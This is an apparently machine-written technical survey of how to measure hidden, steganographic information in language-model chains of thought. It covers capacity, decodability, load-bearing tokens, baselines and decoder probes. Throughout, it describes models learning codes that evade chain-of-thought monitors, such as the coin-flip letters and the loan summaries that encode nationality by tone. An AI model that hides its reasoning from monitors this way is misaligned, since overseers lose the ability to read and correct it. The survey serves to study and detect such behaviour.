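# Measuring hidden information in learned encodings: capacity, decodability and load-bearing use

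## What it means for a learned code to carry information

A large language model usually works through a hard problem in writing before it answers. Developers read this writing, called the chain of thought, or have another model read it, to check what the model is about to do. The check depends on the text meaning what it appears to mean. But in training, a model can acquire a regular link between some information and the wording or form of what it writes, so that the text carries information an overseer does not read from it. Such a link is a learned encoding, or code for short. The information is the payload, and the text that carries it is the message. The sender writes the message and the receiver acts on it. They may be two models working together, but in a chain of thought they are the same model, which writes a note on one line and uses it a few lines later.

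### How a penalty can favour a code

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, explain why ordinary training might produce a code. Training usually rewards correct answers, but it may also penalise some intermediate steps because they make the text too long or are not what the user expects to see. If the model needs those steps to reach the answer, it loses reward whether it drops them or writes them openly. It can avoid both losses by writing the steps in a form that the penalty does not cover.

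Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested this on a task small enough to follow by hand. The prompt gives the starting side of a coin, then a series of relative results: on this flip the coin landed on the same side as before, on that flip on a different side. The model must name the final side. Left alone, it writes down "Heads" or "Tails" after each flip. The experimenters trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning with a reward of the form

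r = r_task − p_CoT

where r_task pays for a correct answer and p_CoT charges for forbidden strings in the chain of thought. The forbidden strings were "Heads" and "Tails", and later in training their shorter forms down to "H" and "T". A plain string search looked for them. No prompt suggested a code. In a successful run the model wrote "R" where it would have written "Heads" and "L" where it would have written "Tails".

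The reward gave the model an incentive to hide its working. A correct answer in the right format scored 1 and a wrong one 0.1. Forbidden strings incurred a penalty of 1 − e^(−0.075n), where n is their weighted count, and a reply of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer lost a further 2 points. If open working brings n to 10, the penalty is 0.53 and a correct answer scores 0.47. At this level of penalty, open working is worse than guessing, since a model that pads its reply with empty words and guesses will be right half the time and score 0.55 on average. A model that tracks the coin in unlisted letters and answers correctly scores the full 1.

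A code that would earn reward must first appear during training before the reward can reinforce it. Only one of three final runs converged. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an earlier account by the same experimenters, lists the codes that successful runs found: "S" and "D" in several runs, "P" and "D" in one, "R" and "L" in one, and in another a pair of characters that looked like H and T but were not on the forbidden list. When the prompt proposed a pair of codewords, the model learned quickly and consistently. On a multiplication task, the same method produced only synonyms, such as "times" for the forbidden asterisk. Finding an arbitrary code seems to have been harder for this small model than using one.

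This kind of pressure also occurs outside experiments. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found benefits from including a chain-of-thought monitor in the training reward, provided the optimisation was light. Developers have also done this by mistake, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes. OpenAI investigated an accident of its own and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely, though not wholly, reassuring. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how much harm such training does.

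The effect does not need language either. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks that learn to turn aerial photographs into maps and maps back into photographs. The networks were trained to make the maps look real and to recover the original photograph from the map. These goals conflict because one map fits many photographs. The networks met both by hiding the missing detail in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. From a patch of map that looked solid grey, the second network reconstructed a white roof with every black dot in place. Adding noise of about 3 brightness levels in 256 to the map did nearly all the damage that noise could do to the reconstruction, and ordinary JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction.

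### Capacity, decodability and load-bearing use

"The text contains a code" can mean several things, and they need different tests.

- **Capacity** is the most information, in bits, that a message can reliably carry through a given channel. The channel includes whatever happens to the text on the way, such as a rewrite by another model.
- **Decodability** is how well a stated reader can recover the payload from the message. A string search, a person and a second language model are different readers, and may get very different amounts out of the same text.
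- **Load-bearing** tokens are tokens whose content the receiver uses, so that changing them changes its answer.

A text can have the capacity to carry information without carrying any. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to tailor its answers to a user's politics, which it had to work out from a puzzle about the user's age and a past president. They assigned a different opening sentence to each of the 18 possible election years. Models that learned to begin with the matching sentence did better than models that answered directly. As a control, they trained a model to begin with one of the same 18 sentences picked at random. This opening had the same capacity, but the model gained nothing from it.

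A payload can also be readable without helping the model compute anything. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked models to hide a given series of digits in the first letters of the sentences of an ordinary answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did this without error for series of eight single digits, and a simple program read them back. Karpov then had five other models solve a hidden problem through the same kind of channel. None did better this way than after writing 400 full stops. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, describe a more confusing case. Their models had to compute a series of values and hide each one in the formatting of an answer. In the failing runs, the first few values were right and the rest were at chance. Schulz et al. think the model probably worked out the early values internally and then merely wrote them down.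 A test that only decodes the text would count those early values as a success.

The case that worries overseers is a model using information that they can't decode. In the coin-flip task, the string search finds nothing in a column of "R" and "L", but the model depends on those letters. Its accuracy falls from 98% to near chance when the experimenters force a fixed letter into the first line.

Suppose a model writes "R" or "L" at random and then answers to match. Changing the letter changes the answer, so the letter is load-bearing, but it holds no information about the coin. Evidence that a model uses a code is therefore not evidence that the code carries a payload. Only capacity is always required, because a channel without it cannot deliver a payload.

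### Counting in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy extends the idea to any uncertain quantity. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A flip that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. No message can convey more information about a payload than the payload's entropy.

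Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty a message removes:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X|Z) is the average entropy of X that remains after reading Z. Let X be the side of a fair coin and Z the letter the model writes. If it always writes "R" for heads and "L" for tails, no uncertainty remains and the letter carries 1 bit. If it writes the wrong letter one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the letter carries 0.53. A letter picked at random carries 0.

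Capacity is the largest mutual information that the channel allows over all possible distributions of the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Z).

An error-free choice between two letters has a capacity of 1 bit, even when a biased coin determines the letter, which then carries only 0.47 bits. A choice among 18 distinguishable opening sentences has a capacity of log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, but Roger and Greenblatt's random openings used none of it.

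The length of a payload is a poor guide to its entropy. Eight freely chosen digits hold 26.6 bits, but Karpov drew the digits from arithmetic sequences. A rising sequence of eight single digits with a constant step can start only at 0, 1 or 2, so its entropy is at most 1.6 bits. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the model can follow the encoding rule, but much weaker evidence about how many bits it can hide.

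The bit count also depends on what the experimenter takes the payload to be. In the coin-flip account, "S" and "D" are interpreted as heads and tails, but a commenter suggested that they might stand for "same" and "different". If so, and if the starting side and the flips are random, a single letter carries 0 bits about the coin's side and 1 bit about whether the coin turned over. The "R" and "L" run was not quite a two-letter code either, since a sample transcript is S, L, R, L, S, R, where "S" appears to mean that the coin stayed as it was.

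The prompt already fixes every state of the coin, so a reader who could do the whole calculation at once would learn nothing from the letters, but they help a model that cannot. The same difficulty arises with any chain of thought, which is why Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure usable information, meaning what a specified class of readers can exploit.

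### The cases a test must tell apart

If the forbidden words have disappeared from the chain of thought and the model still gives an answer, at least five things may be happening. In the table, an "uninformed reader" is a reader of comparable ability who does not know the code.

| Case | What the model might write on the coin task | What the answer depends on | What an uninformed reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
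| Empty reasoning | A stock phrase, then a guess | Nothing in the working | Nothing |
| Internalised reasoning | A row of dots, then the correct side | Computation inside the network while it writes, whatever the tokens | Nothing |
| Openly readable reasoning | The side of the coin in plain words that the penalty list missed | The words | The side of the coin |
| Illegible but unconcealed code | "Flip 1: R" | The letters | An obvious record of something, perhaps not of what |
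| Concealed code | An ordinary remark on another subject, worded according to the coin | The wording | An ordinary remark |

Skaf and colleagues call empty reasoning "vacuous" and expect it wherever training penalises the chain of thought and offers no reward for the task. Internalised reasoning is harder to recognise. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its network, which it can use to compute even when the tokens are meaningless. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note from recent work, in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, that reasoning models often have the correct answer before they finish writing out the steps. Deleting the text should reduce performance if a model relies on internalised reasoning, but not if its reasoning is empty. Replacing the text with the same amount of filler should reduce performance only if the model uses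 the tokens' meaning.

The replacement test cannot separate the last three rows of the table, because the tokens are load-bearing in all of them. To tell open reasoning from a code, someone has to try to read the text, and to tell an unconcealed code from a concealed one, they have to judge how the text looks. Strange wording alone does not show an intent to hide. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy from 2025, has a separate category called "linguistic drift" for compressed sentences, mixed languages and private jargon. One chain of thought may also mix the cases, with some values computed internally and others read back from the text.

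### What authors mean by "steganographic"

Steganography traditionally means hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. Writers on language models use the word more loosely, so whether the coin-flip result counts as an example depends on the definition.

Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic *to a monitor* if that monitor fails to detect it and the tokens are load-bearing. The letters "R" and "L" qualify because the monitor is a string search. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" interchangeably, and ask whether a message gives more usable information to a receiver who knows the code than to a reader who does not. They drop the traditional requirement that the message be indistinguishable from innocent text, because applying it would require a collection of chains of thought known to be innocent, and nobody has a way to certify such a collection.

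Others still require the text to look innocent. Karpov requires the model to conceal that it is hiding anything, and calls the coin-flip letters "ciphered reasoning". Schulz and colleagues require a text that appears to reason about one subject while the model uses it to reason about another, and they class the same letters as encoded reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), by Julian Schulz, excludes text that only reuses words in a constructed language. Schulz and colleagues knew of no demonstration that met this narrower standard before their own in 2026. In it, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden binary state through the arbitrary choices in its answer to a packing problem. It gave the correct final state 92% of the time, compared with 46% without the written working.

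A loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows how much the definitions can differ. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from its summary alone, on data in which the applicant's nationality determined the outcome. The reward penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to write gloomily about English applicants and warmly about Welsh ones, and its decisions were about 90% accurate, compared with the 70% it would have reached by the legitimate rule of comparing income with expenses. The tone is load-bearing and a keyword search would miss it, so the summaries meet Skaf and colleagues' definition if the monitor is a keyword search. Anwar and colleagues expected the trained model to have no advantage over an untrained one, because any capable reader can pick up the tone, and they found none. Karpov calls such writing "dog-whistling"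 and does not count it as steganography.

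## Choosing the task, the payload and the baselines

Anwar and colleagues knew what information might be hidden in their loan summaries because they had made nationality determine the outcome in the training data. Other experimenters choose the payload more directly so that they can check a decoder's output against it. They also have to choose a task and comparison conditions. Weak choices are hard to repair after the experiment because analysis can't make up for a missing comparison.

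### Given and computed payloads

The simplest payload is a random one. To test how well paraphrasing removes hidden information, Roger and Greenblatt gave an encoder a user's question and a random string of bits, and asked it to hide the bits in its answer. The decoder saw the question and the paraphrased answer, but not the bits. Since the bits have nothing to do with the question, any decoding accuracy above chance must come from the text. The experimenter also knows the entropy of the payload in advance.

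A payload computed from the prompt is more realistic than random bits, though, because a model under training pressure needs to hide its working, which follows from the prompt. But anyone who has the prompt may be able to recompute the payload without the message. If two agents share the work, the experimenter can keep the prompt from the receiver. This is impossible in a chain of thought, because the receiver is the same model that read the prompt. The experimenter must instead measure how well the model does with no message. A decoder that sees the prompt raises the same problem, since it can score well by solving the task itself.

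Schulz and colleagues used both kinds of payload in one design. Each test combines an ordinary request (the "main task") with a hidden step-by-step calculation (the "side task"). A fixed rule specifies how the model should record each intermediate value in the surface form of its answer, which ends with a line giving the final value. The experimenters remove that line before a monitor, GPT-5-mini, rates the rest from 1 to 10 for content that does not serve the request. They also switch off the model's chain of thought, so that it can write only in its answer.

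They then varied what the model had to do:

- In *messaging*, the prompt supplies the intermediate values and the model only has to hide them.
- In *encoded reasoning*, the model computes the values and writes them in an obvious code, with no ordinary request to answer.
- In *steganographic reasoning*, the model computes the values and hides them in the answer to the request.

The two easier conditions help explain a failure in the hardest one. When the experimenters trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by reinforcement learning on a five-step calculation, it learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about 100 training steps. In the combined condition, it still recorded only 69% of the values correctly at step 760, where guessing gives 50%. The messaging condition showed that the model could use the format, so the format alone doesn't explain the failure. The model could also do the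 calculation, but it failed when it had to do both together.

### What each comparison is for

The accuracy of a model that uses a code means little unless the experimenter knows what the same model would have scored for reasons other than the code.

| Condition | What the model has to work with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The best guess available without reading the problem | Whether luck explains the score |
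| No message | The problem only, followed at once by an answer | Whether the model can do the task without writing |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens, as many as the message contains | Whether the extra computation during writing explains the gain |
| Random message | A message from the same code, unrelated to the payload | Whether the form of the message explains the gain |
| Plain reasoning | Ordinary written working | Whether the task is within the model's reach at all |

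The model's performance with plain reasoning is the ceiling. If the model fails even when it can write freely, its failure with a code is not evidence about the code. Karpov also added a condition in which the model solves the hidden problem and answers the ordinary question in the same reply, both openly. This helps to separate the effect of doing two tasks from the effect of hiding one of them.

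Chance baselines need more care than they usually get. The common rule is to divide one by the number of possible values, but in real text and tasks those values are not equally likely. Karpov's models had to begin sentences with particular letters, and he estimated from English letter frequencies that ordinary prose would match a given digit about 6% of the time, rather than the 10% expected under the rule. The rule can also underestimate chance, as the shell game below shows.

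Roger and Greenblatt's random opening sentences are the clearest use of a random message. The control model and the models that learned matching sentences each had 2,000 training examples and wrote the same kind of opening before answering. They differed only in the link between the sentence and the election year. Only the matched openings helped (p < 0.03 over six training runs), so the gain did not come from having an introduction or from the extra tokens.

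The control model has to train on random openings. If the experimenter gives random openings to a model that already uses the code, that model will act on the wrong year and may do worse than with no opening at all. Such a swap tests whether the model uses the message, which is a separate question. In a newer model, random openings might also help a little by giving it more tokens to compute over. Matched openings would then need to beat random ones as well as direct answers.

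The instructions can raise the score too. Zolkowski and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 tracked a changing state with about 75.5% accuracy when they asked it to hide its working in the text, against 72.1% without the request. Schulz and colleagues noticed that the prompts explaining the codes also explained the hidden task more fully than the baseline prompt did. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. They added a "matched baseline" with the fuller explanation but no request to encode anything. The fuller explanation alone raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models.

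Qwen3-235B's accuracy was 58.0% with the original baseline, 65.4% with the matched baseline and 70.0% when it was told to use a code based on first letters. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from the explanation. The rest held up in a larger sample, but it didn't come from a code either, because the first letters matched the hidden states no better than chance. Extra room to write didn't explain it either. On the longest sequences, the model scored 48.6% when it wrote an ordinary answer before giving the final state, 49.9% with the matched baseline and 58.3% when told to encode. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to encode something in each sentence made the model go through the task one move at a time, but they haven't tested this. An experimenter with only the accuracy figures would probably have reported a hidden code.

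### Tasks that need written steps

A model has no use for a code if it can do the task in its head. This is the main weakness of running parity, which is the coin-flip task in numbers. The state starts at 0, and each instruction x is 0 to keep it or 1 to flip it. After t instructions the state is

s_t = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_t) mod 2.

Parity does not depend on the order of the flips, so a network can count them all at once instead of tracking the state step by step. In complexity theory, parity belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their gates can count. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a fixed depth and can compute parity in parallel without writing out intermediate steps.

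Schulz and colleagues therefore added a shell game. A ball starts under the first of five cups, at position 0. "Rotate" moves every cup up one place and the last cup to position 0. "Double-Swap" exchanges the cups at positions 0 and 1, and those at 3 and 4. Here the order does matter, because Rotate followed by Double-Swap takes the ball from 0 to 1 and back to 0, while Double-Swap followed by Rotate takes it from 0 to 1 and then to 2.

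Together, the two moves generate a group of 60 rearrangements called A₅. Following such rearrangements is complete for NC¹, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class, and most theorists conjecture that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, a transformer of a given size can follow the ball for only a limited number of moves without writing down its position. The theory does not give this limit, so a ten-move game may or may not exceed it for a particular model, although tampering with the recorded values suggested a limit of three or four steps in the models that Schulz and colleagues trained.

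In the shell game with five cups, the baseline should be the best guess available to someone who knows the rules, which can be right more than 20% of the time. The ball starts at position 0, and both moves take it from there to position 1, so the first recorded value is always 1 and carries no information. Both moves also lead from position 3 to position 4. Each of the other three positions has two possible destinations, so a reader who knows the rules and the previous position can guess the next one at least half the time without seeing the instructions. If the two moves are equally likely, the distribution of final positions after ten moves is still slightly uneven, and always guessing position 1 is right about 24% of the time. An experimenter can find the baseline by simulation before running any model.

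Measured baselines do not always follow the theory. In ten-step parity, GPT-5.5 gave the right final state in 45 of 50 cases without writing anything, so a perfect code could have added only 10 percentage points. At 24 steps, a transformer could still in principle do the task in parallel, but GPT-5.5 scored 46% without writing, no better than chance. Experimenters should measure the no-message baseline at the length the test will use, whatever the task's complexity class.

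GPT-5.5 reached 92% on the packing problem, against a baseline of 46%, the strongest result Schulz and colleagues obtained by prompting alone. This main task is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to find the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Each model had to list 24 trial packings and record one state in each, and none of the other eight models could keep the record going. On the ten-move shell game, no model beat its own no-message baseline when the codes were hidden in text on everyday subjects. GPT-5.5 did beat its baseline when it could write the positions in an obvious code.

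The gap between 46% without the message and 92% with it may not be due to the code alone. GPT-5.5 replied with a single line when it had no message to write, but otherwise wrote 24 lines of packings first. Parity is a task where extra tokens might help a model compute in parallel, and Schulz and colleagues do not report a filler condition here. The code is still the more likely explanation, because every line contained the correct state. Asking for the same 24 packings without a hidden record, and then for the final state, would show how much of the gain came from the writing alone.

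Another way to make sure a task needs written steps is to tune its difficulty to the model. Karpov did this with arithmetic, equations and mazes. He searched for a difficulty level at which the model solved about 90% of problems with plain reasoning and about 30% with a direct answer, then kept only the problems it had solved with reasoning and failed without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes several levels of necessity instead of a yes-or-no label, which suits tasks like these, where the model sometimes succeeds without written steps.

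Keeping only the problems a model got wrong can make its baseline look too low. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each problem correctly on any attempt. If the experimenter discards the problems it got right the first time, its direct answers to the remaining problems are all wrong, but it would get about 30% of them right on a second attempt. Unless the model always gives the same answer, the baseline has to come from a new run on the selected problems.

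### Why filler now matters

Early results gave experimenters little reason to include a filler condition. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes how later results changed this. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use such dots, but only with training designed for it. Ryan Greenblatt later found that large commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gained from filler without special training. On questions that require three linked facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

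Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two open-weight models when they put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to 72%, but it gained only 3 points when it had to add two numbers it had recalled. Filler before the question had no effect.

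An experimenter who compared a coded message with no message could therefore see a gain of 30 points from tokens that carry no information. The dots also complicate the choice of decoder. Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate values from the network's internal activations at the dots with 82% to 94% accuracy. They then copied the activations at the dots from one problem into another. On the sums with one remembered fact, this moved the first problem's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of answers to the second problem. The model was using what it had computed at the dots, even though the dots were identical. A decoder meant to measure what the *text* carries must receive the text without the sender's activations.

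Some meaningless fillers lower accuracy themselves, and almost any code would look useful compared with them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a multiplication test in which lists of animals, colours or other words cut accuracy from 90.6% to almost nothing. When animal names made up a quarter or more of the filler, the model dropped the short answer format and wrote at great length. Brauer and colleagues saw a smaller drop, with scrambled sequences scoring about 10 points below ordered ones. It is safer to try several kinds of filler and compare the code with the best of them. All conditions should also run on the same deployment of the model, since the baseline on the multiplication problems was 99.3% through another provider.

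Karpov counted a hidden message as a success only if the answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model got the same problem wrong both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops as filler. The success rate was at most 11% for every combination of model and problem type, and zero for most.

He also compared the two channels problem by problem with McNemar's test, which counts only the problems where one channel succeeds and the other fails, since the rest don't help to choose between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with filler and none only with the hidden message. The closest result was for GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 14 only with filler and 11 only with the hidden message. The comparison puts an upper limit on how useful the hidden channel can have been.

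The limit applies to messages that escape notice. A hidden message won only if its answer was correct and the monitor detected no open reasoning, whereas filler only had to produce the correct answer. Some of the 128 losses may therefore be problems that the model solved with reasoning the monitor detected. The filler also had the same number of full stops for every problem, so it did not match the length of each message.

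### Less room to detect an effect

The most that a code can add to a model's score is the gap between the ceiling and the best baseline:

headroom = accuracy with plain reasoning − accuracy with filler or no message, whichever is higher.

This gap shrinks as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) measured that ability on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. Their measure was the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. This time had doubled roughly every year for six years and was just over 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

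More recent models can do much more without written working on at least one kind of task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from those tests that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected (summarised in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. These estimates are for competition mathematics, so they can't be compared directly with the 3 minutes in *Think Fast*, which covers many subjects.

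OpenAI researchers found the same tendency in models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business site Инк. They linked it to greater ability, but also to design decisions, training methods and the wish to save computation. If so, two models of similar overall strength may need different tasks, and a baseline from one will not suit the other.

When the baseline is already close to perfect, a real effect is hard to detect and a chance result is easy to overrate. On the ten-step parity task, Schulz and colleagues found one case in which hidden reasoning beat the no-message baseline. GPT-5.5 was right in all 49 of its unsuspicious answers, compared with 45 of 50 in the baseline (p = 0.023). But they tested eight models and took each model's figure from the best of several codes, so one result at this level is weak evidence.

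The usual remedy is a harder or longer task, which lowers the baselines but also requires more of the code. A 24-step calculation needs 24 correct entries, and eight of the nine models in the knapsack test lost track before the end. Some combinations of model and task may have no suitable difficulty level. Karpov found no maze setting at which Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded with plain reasoning and failed without it, so he left the mazes out for both.

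## Testing whether the payload can be read from the message

A decoder probe is a model or rule that an experimenter trains or prompts to recover the payload from the message. If it beats chance on new messages, either the text carries the payload or the decoder recovers it by some other means, and most of the experimenter's work is ruling out the alternatives.

### The procedure

1. Collect messages and record the payload of each one separately. Delete anything that states the payload openly, such as the line with the final answer. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher about a secret input that triggers a backdoor in a program. They then tested whether a reader could recover the secret, but only on messages where it did not appear in plain text.
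2. Split the pairs into training, tuning and test sets. All messages that answer the same question belong in the same set, or the decoder can recognise the question and recall its payload.
3. Choose a decoder and fit it on the training set. Use the tuning set to settle its size, its prompt and when to stop training.
4. Score it once on the test set, value by value if the payload is a series. Converting this accuracy into bits is a separate calculation.
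5. Repeat the fitting and scoring with the controls described below.

The training and test sets can share payloads even when they share no questions. A five-step parity task has only 2⁵ = 32 possible series of states, so each would appear about 31 times in 1,000 messages, and a random split would put nearly all of them in both sets. Ten freely chosen values with five options each allow almost 10 million series, which will rarely repeat.

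### Four decoders

| Decoder | What the experimenter must supply | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The code | Every other code, and the right code after a slip |
| Linear classifier on words | Labelled messages | Codes in layout, word order or context |
| Fine-tuned language model | Labelled messages, often many | Codes too complex for the number of examples |
| The sender in a fresh context | A prompt, and a description of the code if there is one | Codes the sender can write but not read on request |

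A fixed rule is easy to run and cannot memorise anything, but it can't allow for text that departs from the expected format. When Schulz and colleagues tested the code based on first letters, a strict rule recovered 10% to 40% of the two-way states, where guessing gives 50%. It scored below chance because the models rarely began a sentence with any of the words in the code and the rule counted each missing word as an error, not because the models wrote the code backwards. A lenient rule that skipped sentences without one of these opening words did no better. With this rule, Qwen3-235B got the whole series right in at most 8.8% of three-step cases, compared with 12.5% for random letters. Both rules checked only for the code that the prompt requested, so the models could have used a different one.

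A decoding rule can also tolerate changes in wording. Roger and Greenblatt tested a code made of 16 opening sentences after another model had paraphrased the answers. Their decoder used a small language model to find which of the 16 sentences was closest in meaning to the paraphrased opening.

For each possible payload, a linear classifier on words multiplies each word's count by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the payload with the highest total. The weights show which words the decoder relied on, which makes odd results easy to investigate. The classifier would quickly learn one of the codes that Anwar and colleagues planted in loan summaries, where "employment" stood for one nationality and "job" for the other. It would miss another, which used capital or lower-case headings, if the experimenter had converted everything to lower case before counting.

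Fine-tuning a language model removes most of these restrictions. Anwar and colleagues planted six codes, which ranged from the style of lists to whether the same facts were interpreted favourably or unfavourably. A fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B decoded all six with 100% accuracy. These conditions were easy because the payload was a single bit and the experimenters kept only training examples that carried the code correctly. An emergent code may be less consistent.

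When only the sender knows the code, the sender is a natural choice of decoder. Schulz and colleagues let models design their own codes, then gave a fresh copy of the model a description of the code and the finished answer. In their prompting experiments, the model had to describe its code before it received the values, so the description could not contain them. The fresh copy did not receive the instructions for the hidden calculation.

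With reinforcement learning, decoding accuracy reached 99% when the model was given the values to encode, but stayed between 54% and 59% when it also had to compute them. Accuracy depends on both writing and reading the message, so a low score alone doesn't show which failed. The 99% result makes a reading failure less likely, but this evidence is limited because each run had its own codes.

### A decoder that solves the task itself

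A decoder that has the coin-flip prompt can work out each state and may score 100% on a message of random letters.

The control is a decoder with the prompt and no message. *Conditional probing* (2021) puts the comparison in a general form. If B is what the decoder would have anyway, Z is the message and Y is the payload, the message adds

H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,Z),

where H_V is the uncertainty that remains for the best decoder in a chosen class V. In terms of accuracy, this becomes the score with prompt and message minus the score with the prompt alone.

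Scoring the message by itself and subtracting the prompt's score can understate what the message adds. Suppose the payload has two bits, and the prompt reveals one while the message reveals the other. Each scores one bit on its own, so the subtraction gives 0. But a decoder with both recovers two bits and a decoder with only the prompt recovers one, so the message adds one bit.

If the decoder can solve the coin task from the prompt alone, even a perfectly encoded message won't improve its score. Anwar and colleagues therefore told their decoders to answer immediately, without any reasoning of their own. A model trained to use four codewords then scored 52 percentage points higher with its own messages than with the task alone.

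When readers can reason at length, the test needs a further check. Anwar and colleagues made untrained readers think for longer about messages in which "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. The readers did better, but this could have been because longer thinking let them follow the flips. The researchers therefore had GPT-5-mini check how often a reader's reasoning stated what the codewords meant, which also rose with longer thinking. A stricter test would apply the reader's proposed meanings to new messages by a fixed rule, without the prompt.

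It is safer to withhold the prompt from the decoder where possible, but the message may quote the prompt. For example, a chain of thought that repeats "same side" or "different side" before each letter contains everything needed to recompute the answer. The experimenter can delete the repeated instructions from the message or decode it with a rule that reads only the suspected letters.

### A decoder that memorises

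A large decoder can learn a great many messages by heart. If the test messages resemble the training messages, this will look like decoding.

Shuffling the payloads is the simplest control. Before splitting the data, the experimenter randomly reassigns payloads among the questions, keeping one payload for all messages that answer the same question if the original data did. The experimenter then retrains and rescores the decoder. Its score should fall to that of a decoder that always picks the most common payload, and a higher score points to a leak between the training and test sets. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats such a shuffle 10 times and averages the scores. Ten shuffles give a usable average but only weak evidence that the real score isn't due to luck, because even if it beats all ten, the permutation test gives p = 1/11, or about 0.09.

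Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a related control for decoders that read a network's internal activations. Their decoders had to name the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No grammatical knowledge helps with such labels, so a decoder can only memorise them. They defined

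selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear decoder scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and kept accuracy on the real task at 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

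The method needs care with learned codes because the links between message and payload are often arbitrary. In Roger and Greenblatt's code, for example, each of 18 opening sentences stood for an election year. If an experimenter gives each sentence a random year as a control, a decoder will learn the random list as easily as the real one, and selectivity will be close to zero even though the code is real. Random labels therefore belong on features that should *not* carry the payload, such as the question or the topic. Shuffling the years among the messages also works for the sentences, because it breaks the link between sentence and year.

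*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem with strong decoders. Its decoder, a prompted language model, scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap made it the least selective decoder in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Low selectivity shows only that a decoder *could* have memorised its answers.

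Later work still supports using some control. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared control tasks with control functions, which randomise the decoder's input but not the labels. They showed that the two methods have almost the same error when measured by cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The error is small if the decoder fits the real and control data about equally well, but nobody can calculate it exactly.

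Zhu and Rudzicz found rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16 between the two methods across more than 10,000 decoder settings, so their further claim that the methods agree closely in practice is harder to accept. These correlations were about as high as those between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same method, but they are low enough that the choice of control could change which decoder looks best. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline and treats a low value as inconclusive.

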